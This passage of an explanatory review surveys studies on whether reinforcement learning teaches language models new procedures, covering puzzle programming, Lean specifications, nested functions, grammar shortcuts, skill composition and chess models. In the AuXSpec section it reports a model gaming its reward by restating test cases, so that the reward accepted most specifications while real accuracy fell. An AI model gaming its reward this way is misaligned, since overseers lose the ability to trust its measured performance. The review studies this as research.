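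They proved that the mix of training problems determines how training progresses. If problem lengths increase gradually, progress is steady because success at one length makes the next one learnable. If there are large gaps between lengths, long plateaus alternate with sudden rises. They observed both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers with different numbers of digits. Their proof assumes that the network already knows the individual steps, so the same mechanism could explain a late jump on HAS even if RL taught the model no new step.

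### How much the reward designer supplied

One could object that partial credit gave the model part of the solution. The researchers had to choose tests where passing more of them meant real progress, and RL failed without that guidance.

But both rewards used the same tests, and neither included an example program or instructions for recovering from a mismatch. The designers' partial credit measured how close the model was to a solution, but the model wrote every program it learned from. When partial credit ended, the model still produced almost no complete solutions, and it became reliable only under the pass/fail reward.

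The researchers also taught the model to solve HAS without giving partial credit for it. They trained the model on three basic families, then on REGEX and finally on HAS, which it almost completely mastered. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty, the model made little progress on HAS. REGEX and HAS both involve matching patterns, whereas COMPR involves reading the colours as binary digits and checking whether the number is large enough. The intermediate puzzles had to be easy enough to learn and also teach something needed to solve HAS.

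In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) independently reached a similar conclusion. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a list of links in a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found a correct path during training with ordinary pass/fail rewards. It also failed with three other, more elaborate methods, two of which score individual steps of an answer.

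Those two methods fail because they judge a step by whether it raises the chance that the rest of the answer will succeed. If every continuation fails, every step gets the same score. Prakash and Buvanesh tried using a stronger model to write the continuations. This produced different scores for at least half the steps, but the model being trained still didn't learn the task and often ended up repeating characters. With credit for individual tests, as in Manufactoria, an incomplete program can earn some reward even if nobody has found a full solution.

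Training with pass/fail rewards alone worked once the training set included easier networks with five branches of five points each. Other easy networks didn't help. On networks with only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. On networks whose branches were only two points long, it learned to look up a single link. Mixing all the available difficulty levels also worked, so the researchers didn't have to know in advance which easy problems would be useful.

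In a related test, a model trained only on the five-by-five networks solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. It had learned a search method on problems it could already sometimes solve, and the method carried over to problems the starting model had never solved. Both studies show that a person can often make an apparently impossible task learnable by choosing a better reward or better training problems, without supplying any solutions. Neither is evidence that pass/fail RL can find a solution from nothing.

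### Harder, combined and different problems

The model solved new HAS puzzles, so it had not just memorised programs for particular colour runs. To test wider transfer, Sun and colleagues used another task, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a Python program to calculate where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. Some scenes add features such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls.

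The researchers trained the Qwen3 model with a pass/fail reward on 6,000 basic scenes of six kinds. The model could already solve some of them, so it needed no partial credit. Its success rate on the training scenes still rose suddenly, to about 70% near step 200. The table shows how it did on new scenes after 300 steps of training.

| Test scenes | Solved after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
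| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Combinations of features it had trained on separately | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | near 0% |

The model had solved almost none of the combined scenes before RL. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming than in mathematics because a program can simply merge two pieces of code.

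They describe the repeating motion as qualitatively new and attribute the failures to the need for a different kind of solution. But an accurate general simulation should handle special starting conditions as well as ordinary ones, so the failures suggest that the model had learned to write code that works for typical scenes without mastering the underlying physics. The starting model also partly had this skill already, so these results don't show how far the skill learned on HAS would transfer.

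### Writing program specifications

*AuXSpec*, from November 2026, provides evidence from a more practical task. The model reads a programming problem in English and writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct, but not how to compute the outputs. It includes a version that a computer can run on examples of right and wrong outputs. Other language models then judge whether the specification captures the original problem.

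Before RL, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples, so RL did not start from a base model. About two-thirds of those examples came from a process that used other models, including Kimi-K3, which was much better at this task. The researchers then ran RL on 8,579 other problems, none of which appeared in the 300-problem test. The figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 256 attempts |
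|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.8-27B | 4.5 | 14.3 | not reported |
| After SFT | 18.7 | 40.7 | 85.7 |
| After RL | 65.7 | 84.3 | 96.3 |

As mentioned earlier, the gain at 256 attempts was 33 problems added and one lost. Both models had the same maximum number of attempts. The researchers began with 64 samples per problem from the SFT model and 32 from the RL model, then drew more from each model only for problems it had not yet solved. They used a temperature of 0.6 for this comparison and 0.3 for comparisons with fewer attempts.

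The SFT model could probably solve some of the 33 problems with more attempts, since 256 failures don't rule out a small success rate. Its coverage was still growing, by 4.3 points between 64 and 128 attempts and by 2.7 points between 128 and 256. If each further doubling added about 70% as much as the previous one, its coverage would level off near 92%, below the RL model's 96.3%. If RL had made no difference, chance should have produced similar numbers of gains and losses, but there were 33 gains and one loss.

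A more serious problem is that an accepted specification can be wrong. When experts reviewed 100 accepted outputs, they found errors in 10. RL and the test used the same kinds of judge, so RL may have taught the model to make errors that these judges miss. If so, the RL model may not have solved some of the problems that only it appeared to solve.

As in Manufactoria, the researchers used partial credit. A specification earned 0.1 if it failed to compile, usually 0.2 if it compiled but failed its tests, 0.4 if it failed only the final quality check, and 1 if it succeeded completely. In 37% of the groups for specification tasks, no rollout succeeded completely, but partial credit still produced different rewards within 88% of those groups. These percentages, which the researchers calculated from saved rollouts, show that partial credit provided a signal but don't measure how much the model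 learned from it.

The reward needed careful design. When the researchers removed the judges while training a smaller model, it learned to restate the given test cases instead of describing the problem. Near the end of that run, the reward accepted about 85% of its specifications, but the model solved only 20% of the test problems in one attempt, down from 36% earlier.

The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from the Manufactoria study. Before training, none of its 1,200 specifications compiled. SFT raised its success rate to 1.2%, and 120 steps of RL then raised it to 24.0%, with the score still increasing. The first successes came from SFT, whereas in the Manufactoria study the model reached them through partial credit.

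SFT also makes the 33-to-one result harder to interpret, because it damaged some of the larger model's other abilities. The original Qwen3.8-27B scored 84.1% on AIME 2025. Its score fell to 31.0% after SFT and recovered to 69.3% after RL, even though the RL tasks involved specifications and code. Some of RL's gain in coverage on specifications may likewise have come from restoring abilities that SFT had suppressed. Giving the original model 256 attempts per problem would be a useful check, although it might still fail many problems because it had not learned the required format.

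## New procedures built from known steps

In the Manufactoria and Lean experiments, nobody knew exactly which parts of a solution the starting model had already mastered. Other researchers have dealt with this by teaching a model the parts first. They then run RL to see whether the model learns to combine them, and sample the starting model many times to see whether it could already do so.

### Nested string functions

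Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that alter a string of letters (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). Each function had a meaningless name, such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the name what the function did.

Suppose g shortens each run of the same letter to a single letter, and f adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. If x is "balloon", g(x) is "balon" and f(g(x)) is "balonnolab". Applying f before g gives "balonolab", which is wrong. To solve the problem, the model has to know both functions, apply the inner one first and pass its result to the outer one.

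Training had two stages. In the first, the researchers showed the model a function's code and asked for its output on a given string. They kept the correct answers, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each function did. In the second, the model saw only the functions' names, and the researchers ran RL with a pass/fail reward on single functions, nested pairs or a mixture of the two. They used different functions for training and testing in this stage, so the model could not succeed by memorising pairs.

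The researchers compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model attempts the training problems, they fine-tune it on its correct answers, and the cycle repeats. The figures are percentages of test problems solved in one attempt.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
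| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two. But its skill carried over only partly to longer combinations. A model that applied each function correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would solve 64% of pairs and 51% of triples, which is almost twice as many triples as this model solved.

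The researchers then tested whether the skill would transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can reach 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. They fine-tuned a model on the basics of both tasks, then ran RL only on string functions. RL on nested functions raised its accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from about 17% to 35%, compared with 20% after RL on single functions. A model that had learned to nest string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

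On problems with one or two functions, extra attempts narrowed the performance gap between the models before and after RL, as in the Tsinghua study. On harder problems, extra attempts widened the gap. With five functions, it grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found only sharpening partly because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve given many attempts, so RL put little pressure on the models to learn anything else.

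A widening gap does not prove that the starting model cannot solve the problems. If RL raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the gap grows from 0.1 percentage points at one attempt to 63 at 1,024 attempts, then almost disappears by a million attempts. The result does show that RL greatly increased success rates on problems that the starting model could not solve in any ordinary number of attempts.

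The model's errors raise another doubt, because RL may have restored an ability rather than created one. On three-function problems before RL, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and misread it in most of the rest. After RL on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors came from misapplying a single function. Llama must have seen many nested function calls in pretraining, so the fine-tuning on single functions may have given it a habit of stopping after one, which RL then broke. Breaking that habit might also have helped with Countdown. But if fine-tuning had merely suppressed the ability, imitating the model's correct answers on pairs should have restored it, and that method reached only 15% on new pairs. Putting the functions' code back in the prompt before RL would test whether the model can already work through nested calls.

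### A grammar with checkable steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this uncertainty by pretraining their own model. It was a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and they trained it only on strings they had generated.

The strings follow a grammar with an alphabet of 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one, two or three particular strings, and any of those strings can contract back into the letter. One version of the grammar includes these rules: a expands into qs, q into nd, and s into iq. A model can therefore contract ndiq into a in three steps:

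1. ndiq becomes qiq, because nd contracts to q.
2. qiq becomes qs, because iq contracts to s.
3. qs becomes a.

The pretraining data consisted of random chains of expansions and contractions with no goal. Each step applied one rule in one place. For RL, the researchers expanded a letter several times and asked the model to contract the resulting string back to that letter. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it ended with the right letter and each step started from the string the previous step had produced. The reward did not require steps to follow the grammar, so a model could also earn it with steps that broke the rules.

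Answers were limited to 256 tokens. The model had to write out the whole string before and after every step, so a long solution might not fit. In group 1, the shortest solution using only single steps fit within the limit. In groups 2 to 5, it was one to four steps too long. RL used problems from groups 1 to 3, and the test covered all five groups.

To solve a problem in the harder groups, the model had to do more in each step. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could classify each step that the model wrote:

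- A macro does several successive steps at once. Rewriting nds as a is a macro, because nd contracts to q and qs then contracts to a.
- A parallel step makes independent contractions at the same time, such as rewriting ndiq as qs.
- A spurious step breaks the rules, such as rewriting nd as s.

Before RL, the researchers sampled the base model up to 1,024 times on 16 test problems from each group. The table shows how many it solved.

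| Attempts per problem | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | All 80 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 (11.25%) |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 (13.75%) |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 (17.5%) |

Ten of the 14 solved problems came from group 1, where no shortcut was necessary. In groups 4 and 5, the base model failed 32,768 times in a row, so we can be 95% confident that its average success rate there was below about 1 in 11,000. After RL, the model solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts, although it had not trained on any so far over the limit.

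The token limit made these problems hard by design. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of them one step at a time, as the thinking models in Yang's comparison solved more problems when they had enough tokens to finish. It would probably still have been unreliable, since it failed six of the group 1 problems in all 1,024 attempts. The change in the model's method is therefore the clearest evidence that RL taught it something.

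At first, RL mainly strengthened the single steps the model already knew. Macros became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. Parallel steps became common later still. The model found new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it wrote were ones it had used at earlier checkpoints, so it had a stock of shortcuts it could apply to new problems.

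Whether RL could do this depended on pretraining. The researchers varied the weight that their random generator gave to contractions. If three expansions and one contraction were possible, the generator chose the contraction 25% of the time at a weight of 1 and 57% at a weight of 4. A higher weight also made several contractions in a row more likely. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably learned macros or parallel steps during RL.

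To separate the two effects, the researchers pretrained another model on data with as many contractions as the data for a weight of 2, but fewer in a row. During RL, this model behaved much like the one with a weight of 1. Besides knowing the individual rules, the base model therefore needed practice at applying several contractions in succession, which RL could then compress into single steps.

### Learning from failures

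Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared RL with rejection fine-tuning on the same problems. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon levelled off, while RL kept improving it, and its final lead was largest on the hardest groups of problems. Both methods led the model to try shortcuts. Most of these were spurious after rejection fine-tuning, while RL produced fewer spurious shortcuts and more valid ones.

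A spurious step can appear in a successful answer because the reward depends mainly on the final letter. Imitation trains on the entire answer, so it copies the bad step along with the good ones. GRPO also uses the failed answers to the same problem. Suppose n of the G answers in a group succeed, and a particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the step gives

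total advantage = √(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

GRPO therefore makes a step more likely if it is more common among the successes than among the failures, and less likely if it is less common. The experiment used groups of four answers. If two succeed and two fail, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. A valid macro that appears in one success and no failures has a total of +1, so GRPO reinforces it. A spurious step that appears in one success and both failures has a total of −1, so GRPO suppresses it. Imitation uses only the successes, and the macro and the spurious step each appear in one of them, so it has the same effect on both.

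This argument has limits, some of which the researchers point out. They show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, imitation and RL would initially change the model in the same direction. Imitation would also make a step less likely if it appeared less often in successes than in the model's answers overall. The advantage of learning from failures must therefore come from training repeatedly on small samples, as real runs do. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures, because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes and imitation does not.

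### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

Each macro in the grammar is a fixed string of letters, so the model could have memorised the ones that earned rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose inputs are true or false.

One of the gates is exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. B ⊕ B is therefore always false. To simplify A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) one gate at a time, the model first replaces B ⊕ B with 0 (false) and then replaces A ⊕ 0 with A. A macro replaces A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) with A in one step.

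The researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens and used SFT to teach the model what the gates did and how to remove them one at a time. They did not demonstrate any of the macros they later tested. RL then rewarded only correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

After SFT, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose single-step solutions fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved those with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in four groups of 40, ordered by increasing length, with 16 attempts per circuit. The researchers checked these solutions with exact Boolean algebra and found every step valid. Each solution used at least one macro.

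The table shows how often the model used four simplifications correctly on test circuits where they applied. X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Simplification | Needed during RL | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

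The variables differed from circuit to circuit, so the model had learned general operations rather than particular strings. It also extended them to the third simplification, which works much like the first two, by dropping a part of the expression that is always true or always false. It never used the fourth, which works differently.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, and the model may have matched the arbitrary tokens to familiar logic gates. RL might then have drawn on rules the model had already learned. The fourth simplification counts against this, because it is the absorption law, a standard textbook rule that would have been an obvious one to draw on.

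### When separate skills did not combine

Several other studies found that RL did little or nothing to help models combine skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs of mathematical skills, with each training problem requiring only one of the two. For one pair, they trained it to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then tested it on finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL greatly improved the separate skills, but for almost every pair the improvement did not carry over to problems that required both.

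*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using RL to train models to work with data structures such as lists and search trees. Some models were trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. RL on single operations brought little or no improvement on sequences, while RL on sequences improved both. The difference was greatest on problems that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Models trained on single operations could do each part almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole problem quickly fell to nearly zero as problems grew.

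Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found no gain in one experiment even though RL included combined problems. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model arithmetic in a number system with eleven elements, relabelled with arbitrary symbols. The model learned to carry out a series of operations and to find an unknown starting number by undoing them. They then ran RL on problems that chained three to five of these tasks, each using the answer to an earlier one. Accuracy improved substantially if SFT had included some problems that combined two tasks, but not at all if SFT had covered the tasks only separately. They concluded that RL can extend a model's ability to combine skills but does not teach it from scratch.

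Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a different conclusion about what the model needs first. They invented biographies, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model some of the facts in them through SFT, and supplied other facts in the prompt. A combined question required both kinds. For example, one prompt named a company's new chief editor and asked for the occupation of that person's business partner, which the model had to remember.

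SFT on combined questions produced 90% accuracy on the kinds of question the model had practised, but only 18% on questions involving relations it had never been trained to use, such as "advisor". SFT on the two skills separately produced 35% and 24% respectively. RL on combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model that had learned both skills separately. It improved models that had learned only one skill much less, and barely improved models that had started with combined questions.

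The same difference appeared under repeated sampling. RL's advantage persisted up to 512 attempts for the model that had learned the skills separately, but was almost gone by 32 for the model that had learned from combined questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that RL creates a combined skill in the first case and only amplifies an existing one in the second. They do not show that the first model would never catch up without RL if given more attempts, but RL also changed the kind of errors it made. Before RL, it usually went wrong early, while reading facts from the prompt. Afterwards, most of its errors came late and involved facts it had to remember, so it had become better at connecting the two sources.

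*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the most negative result. The models were given grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation and had to write a program that performed it, using a set of 119 functions. After SFT on single-function programs, RL produced no correct two-function programs. When SFT included two-function programs, RL raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but added nothing at 256 or more attempts. It did not help with programs of three or four functions.

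Ma and Anand found that the choice of SFT examples mattered far more. Some two-function programs have a single-function shortcut. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Training on such examples taught the models almost nothing about combining functions. But 250 examples, all without shortcuts, were enough to raise the share of two-function problems solved within 64 attempts from zero to 33.6%.

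### Why the studies disagree

Differences in what the models practised during RL explain part of the disagreement. *OMEGA* gave its model no combined problems, and Yuan and colleagues also saw almost no benefit on problems combining three or more functions when they ran RL on single functions alone. The comparison by He and colleagues supports the same explanation. RL on separate skills makes each one more accurate but doesn't reward the model for connecting them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses most of the string functions, treats ways of connecting them, such as feeding the results of two functions into a third, as skills too. On this view, a model that knows only the functions still lacks the skills to connect them.

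Practicing skills separately can be enough for a model to combine them, as in the bouncing-ball experiment by Sun and colleagues, where the model may only have had to merge two pieces of code. *OMEGA*, by several of the same researchers, deliberately uses problems that a model could not solve by applying two skills in sequence.

When RL does include combined problems, the model still has to solve some of them before it can learn. Cheng and colleagues' model could already answer between 24% and 35% of the combined questions. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, the easiest combination. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight to problems with three to five parts, which may have been too hard for a model that had never seen two-part ones. Their task also has only eleven possible answers, so a model that guesses is right about 9% of the time. Rewards for lucky guesses could have outweighed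 the few for sound reasoning. This is less of a problem when the answer is a transformed string, because a guess is almost always wrong. Training their model with RL on two-part problems would show whether it needed to see worked examples first.

The scale of training also differed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 problems for RL and updated only a small set of added parameters, while Yuan and colleagues used 50,000 problems and a larger model. In the grammar study, macros began to spread only around iteration 5,000, so a short run could have missed them. But iterations in different experiments are not equivalent, and nobody has yet tested whether longer training would change the negative results.

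The remaining difference is whether the problem specifies how to combine the steps. The expression f(g(x)) names both functions and gives their order, so the model only has to carry them out. Ma and Anand's models had to discover which functions to use. With 119 functions, there are up to 14,161 ordered pairs and about 1.7 million ordered triples, although many would combine functions that don't fit together. Each added function gives the model one more step to carry out in a string problem, but can make the search in a grid problem a hundred times larger. RL from final answers alone is therefore much less likely to find a first success on grid problems.

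The findings on SFT with combined problems are harder to reconcile. It was essential for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, but it left RL with almost nothing to add in Cheng and colleagues' study. The likely reason is a difference in training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues mixed two-part problems with problems on the individual parts, then used RL on longer chains. Cheng and colleagues trained their model on thousands of combined questions without separate practice on either skill, and it apparently memorised particular routes to an answer. A model may learn what to do from a few combined examples, but if it is given many, it may succeed without learning the parts.

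### Whether a combined procedure is new

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve previously unsolvable problems, so a new combination can count. A program can be new even though its author used only existing commands, and a model's procedure should likewise count as new even if the model could already do each step. A more useful test is whether someone who studied the starting model could have found the whole procedure in its answers.

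The grammar study comes closest to passing this test. Pretraining contained no macros or parallel steps, the base model almost never solved the hardest problems, and after RL the model repeatedly used the same shortcuts on new problems. But RL built each macro from tokens that were already likely, because during training the program picked every token from the model's five most likely tokens at that point. Over thousands of updates, the model assembled these tokens into procedures that sampling the base model 1,024 times would not have revealed.

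Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, describe a less clear case. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, after removing every puzzle that called for the pattern A/B + C or an extension of it. After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used these patterns correctly anyway. The base model could also write them, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. RL had therefore taught the model when to use expressions it could already write.

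That skill extended to longer puzzles but was weaker on some kinds of expression. The trained model solved 68% of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, although it had trained on at most four numbers. It did worse on expressions such as A/(B − C/D), where it has to write the division before working out the complicated part that follows. It was right 61% of the time when it divided one number by an expression containing the other three, compared with 88% when it divided one pair by another. Park and colleagues suggest that expressions like A/(B − C/D) are hard because the model has to plan ahead, so knowing all four arithmetic operations does not make every combination of them equally easy to learn.

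In the main experiment in *Select and Improve*, RL added no new procedure. Each problem in the eleven-element number system was easier to solve either forwards or backwards, depending on its type. When SFT had taught the model only one direction, the model never discovered the other during RL, and its accuracy on problems that needed the other direction hardly changed. When SFT had taught both and the model chose between them at random, RL raised its accuracy on longer problems from 47% to 96%. Most of that gain came from learning which direction to use, so a large improvement can come mainly from selecting among procedures the model already has.

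## Chess models: predicting the result of RL from pretraining

In the grammar study, RL built shortcuts only in models whose pretraining had included enough contractions in a row. Few researchers can vary pretraining and RL together, because pretraining a capable language model even once is expensive. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made this affordable by training small models to play chess. Because a chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, they could also estimate the probability of every move before and after RL, which nobody can do for every possible answer to a mathematics problem.

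### From human games to puzzles

The models went through pretraining, SFT and RL like ordinary language models, but they read and wrote only chess moves. Their vocabulary had 81 tokens, and each move took four. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on games people played on the website Lichess in 2022. The full collection came to 54 billion tokens. The researchers removed every game that passed through a position used in later training or testing.

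SFT then taught the models to reason before moving. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained chess model played out several possible continuations, and a program arranged them in a list. A judge such as the chess engine Stockfish picked the best continuation as the answer. The models therefore learned to write their reasoning as candidate moves and replies, with no words.

For RL, the researchers used GRPO with 8 rollouts per puzzle. A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if it contained every correct move in the solution. Of the 62,300 training puzzles, 70% came from the two easiest of five difficulty levels. The main experiment used 36 pretrained checkpoints from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each had been pretrained on a different amount of data, and each went through the same SFT and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL.

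### What RL did to individual moves

To see how RL changed a model's choices, the researchers sampled 128 reasoning traces for each position and averaged the move probabilities that followed them. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model after SFT and at several points during 750 steps of RL. They then sorted the positions by what had happened to the correct move. The three main categories were:

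- **Amplification:** the correct move was already among the model's three most likely moves, and its probability rose.
- **Tail discovery:** the correct move started outside the top three with a probability below 5%, and RL lifted it into the top three.
- **Wrong-mode amplification:** the correct move stayed outside the top three, while the wrong move that had been most likely gained probability.

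On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves. On harder ones, it more often raised correct moves that had been unlikely (tail discovery), but also more often strengthened wrong moves that were already likely (wrong-mode amplification). In one puzzle from the hardest level, the pretrained model gave about 95% of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread that probability over many moves but left the correct one unlikely. RL then made the correct move the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial share. The correction therefore came from both SFT and RL.

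"Discovery" overstates some of these changes. A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 128. If the test allows a hundred attempts, making such a move common is sharpening. But a puzzle may need several such moves in a row. A model that gives each of three correct moves a probability of 4% solves the whole puzzle about once in 16,000 attempts, so making these moves common could amount to expansion. The study can't show whether it did, because it measured coverage only up to 16 attempts.

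Within that limit, RL raised pass@1 in every model size and kept raising it as training continued. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter models, but for larger ones it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often did more for pass@16. The mixture of changes to individual moves can explain this. Take an invented test of three puzzles, each with a one-move solution:

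| | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move already likely | 40% | 90% | about 100% | 100% |
| Rare correct move gains | 4% | 30% | 48% | 99.7% |
| Rare correct move loses to a wrong one | 4% | 0.5% | 48% | 8% |
| Average | 16% | 40% | 65% | 69% |

The likely move accounts for most of the gain in pass@1 but adds nothing to pass@16, which was already close to 100%. One of the two rare moves raises pass@16 a lot, and the other lowers it by about the same amount.

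The researchers also tested whether RL simply sharpens the model's move probabilities by the same amount in every position. If so, each move's probability after RL would be its probability after SFT raised to a fixed power α and rescaled. The best single value of α rose during training and reached 1.35 at step 750, so RL did sharpen the model's choices on average. But this rule accounted for only 17% of the change in move probabilities. Fitting a separate α to each position still accounted for only about half of the change in the median position, and the middle half of the fitted values ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. Raising probabilities to a positive power also keeps the moves in the same order, so this kind of sharpening could not lift a move from fifth place to first.

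This rules out uniform sharpening of moves, but it doesn't quite rule out the hypothesis behind power sampling. Karan and Du's method sharpens complete answers, including the reasoning, whereas the chess test first averaged over the reasoning. Sharpening complete answers can change which move is most likely, as in the earlier example with two openings.

During RL, the models also listed better moves in their reasoning and became more likely to include the correct one. They considered more alternatives at each point but did not look further ahead, and they still rarely found long solutions in full. So these models improved mainly at generating good candidate moves and choosing among them.

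### A formula for accuracy after RL

Shen and colleagues next looked for a way to predict a model's accuracy after RL from its pretraining. Their main predictor was pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in games it has not seen. It is the natural logarithm of the model's perplexity on those games, so lower is better. They combined it with the amount of RL in one formula:

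R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is pass@1, measured after RL, on puzzles of the third and fourth difficulty levels, where no model came close to a perfect score. C is RL compute, the number of arithmetic operations used for RL, and C_ref is a reference amount, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ operations.

The term f(L) is the predicted accuracy of a model with pretraining loss L at the reference amount, C = C_ref, where the rest of the formula is zero. The researchers fitted f(L) as a curve that rises more and more steeply as loss falls. With their published values, cutting the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the predicted accuracy from about 24% to 43%.

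The term g(N, T) is the number of points that a model with N parameters and T pretraining tokens gains each time RL compute grows tenfold. Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of T and the speed of improvement. The researchers also refitted the formula with one model size left out at a time. Across these fits, ten times more pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times more parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

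Suppose a model's loss gives f(L) = 40%, and its size and pretraining data give g = 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. At 100 times the reference compute, which is two tenfold increases, the predicted result is 40 + 2 × 5 = 50%. An error in g has a larger effect further from the reference compute. If the true gain were 4 points per tenfold increase, the model would reach only 48%, and at 10,000 times the reference compute the prediction would be 4 points too high.

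### How well the formula works

Ranking the 36 runs by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy after RL. The strength of the rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰.

However, these accuracies come from a straight line the researchers fitted to each run, and not all are measurements. By their method of counting compute, even the longest possible run of a 20-million-parameter model would have used less than 10¹⁹ operations, so its accuracy at 10²⁰ is a projection. The near-perfect correlation at 10²⁰ operations therefore partly reflects how regular the fitted lines are.

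Pretraining loss predicted accuracy less well before RL than after it. A curve of the same general shape explained about 98% of the variation in accuracy at the reference amount of RL, but only 70% after SFT alone. One possible reason is that SFT left some models performing below their potential and RL brought them closer to it. A likely contributor, which the researchers mention, is that their planned adjustment to how the models encode token positions was not active when SFT introduced longer texts. Models, especially small ones, did better after SFT when the adjustment was active. The additional training in RL may have compensated for the missing adjustment.

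If so, a model's pretraining loss can predict its ability after RL better than a test of the model before RL can. This fits the view that RL elicits latent abilities but doesn't prove it, because better pretraining could also help a model learn new abilities faster during RL, and accuracy after RL would be just as predictable.

The researchers tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time and predicting its results from the other 35. The typical error was about 1 percentage point when they used the run's measured pretraining loss, and about 2 points when they predicted that loss from the model's size and data. The formula predicted differences between runs better than changes within a single run. With predicted loss, its forecast for the median run was less accurate than a flat line at that run's average. The researchers attribute this to runs that barely improved, where even a small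 error is large relative to the improvement.

In a harder test, the researchers left out every run of one model size at a time. The error stayed below 2 points for the three smaller sizes but was 4.8 points for the 680-million-parameter models, which were more than three times as large as any of the others. The researchers treat 4.8 points as the best estimate of the error to expect just beyond the sizes they tested.

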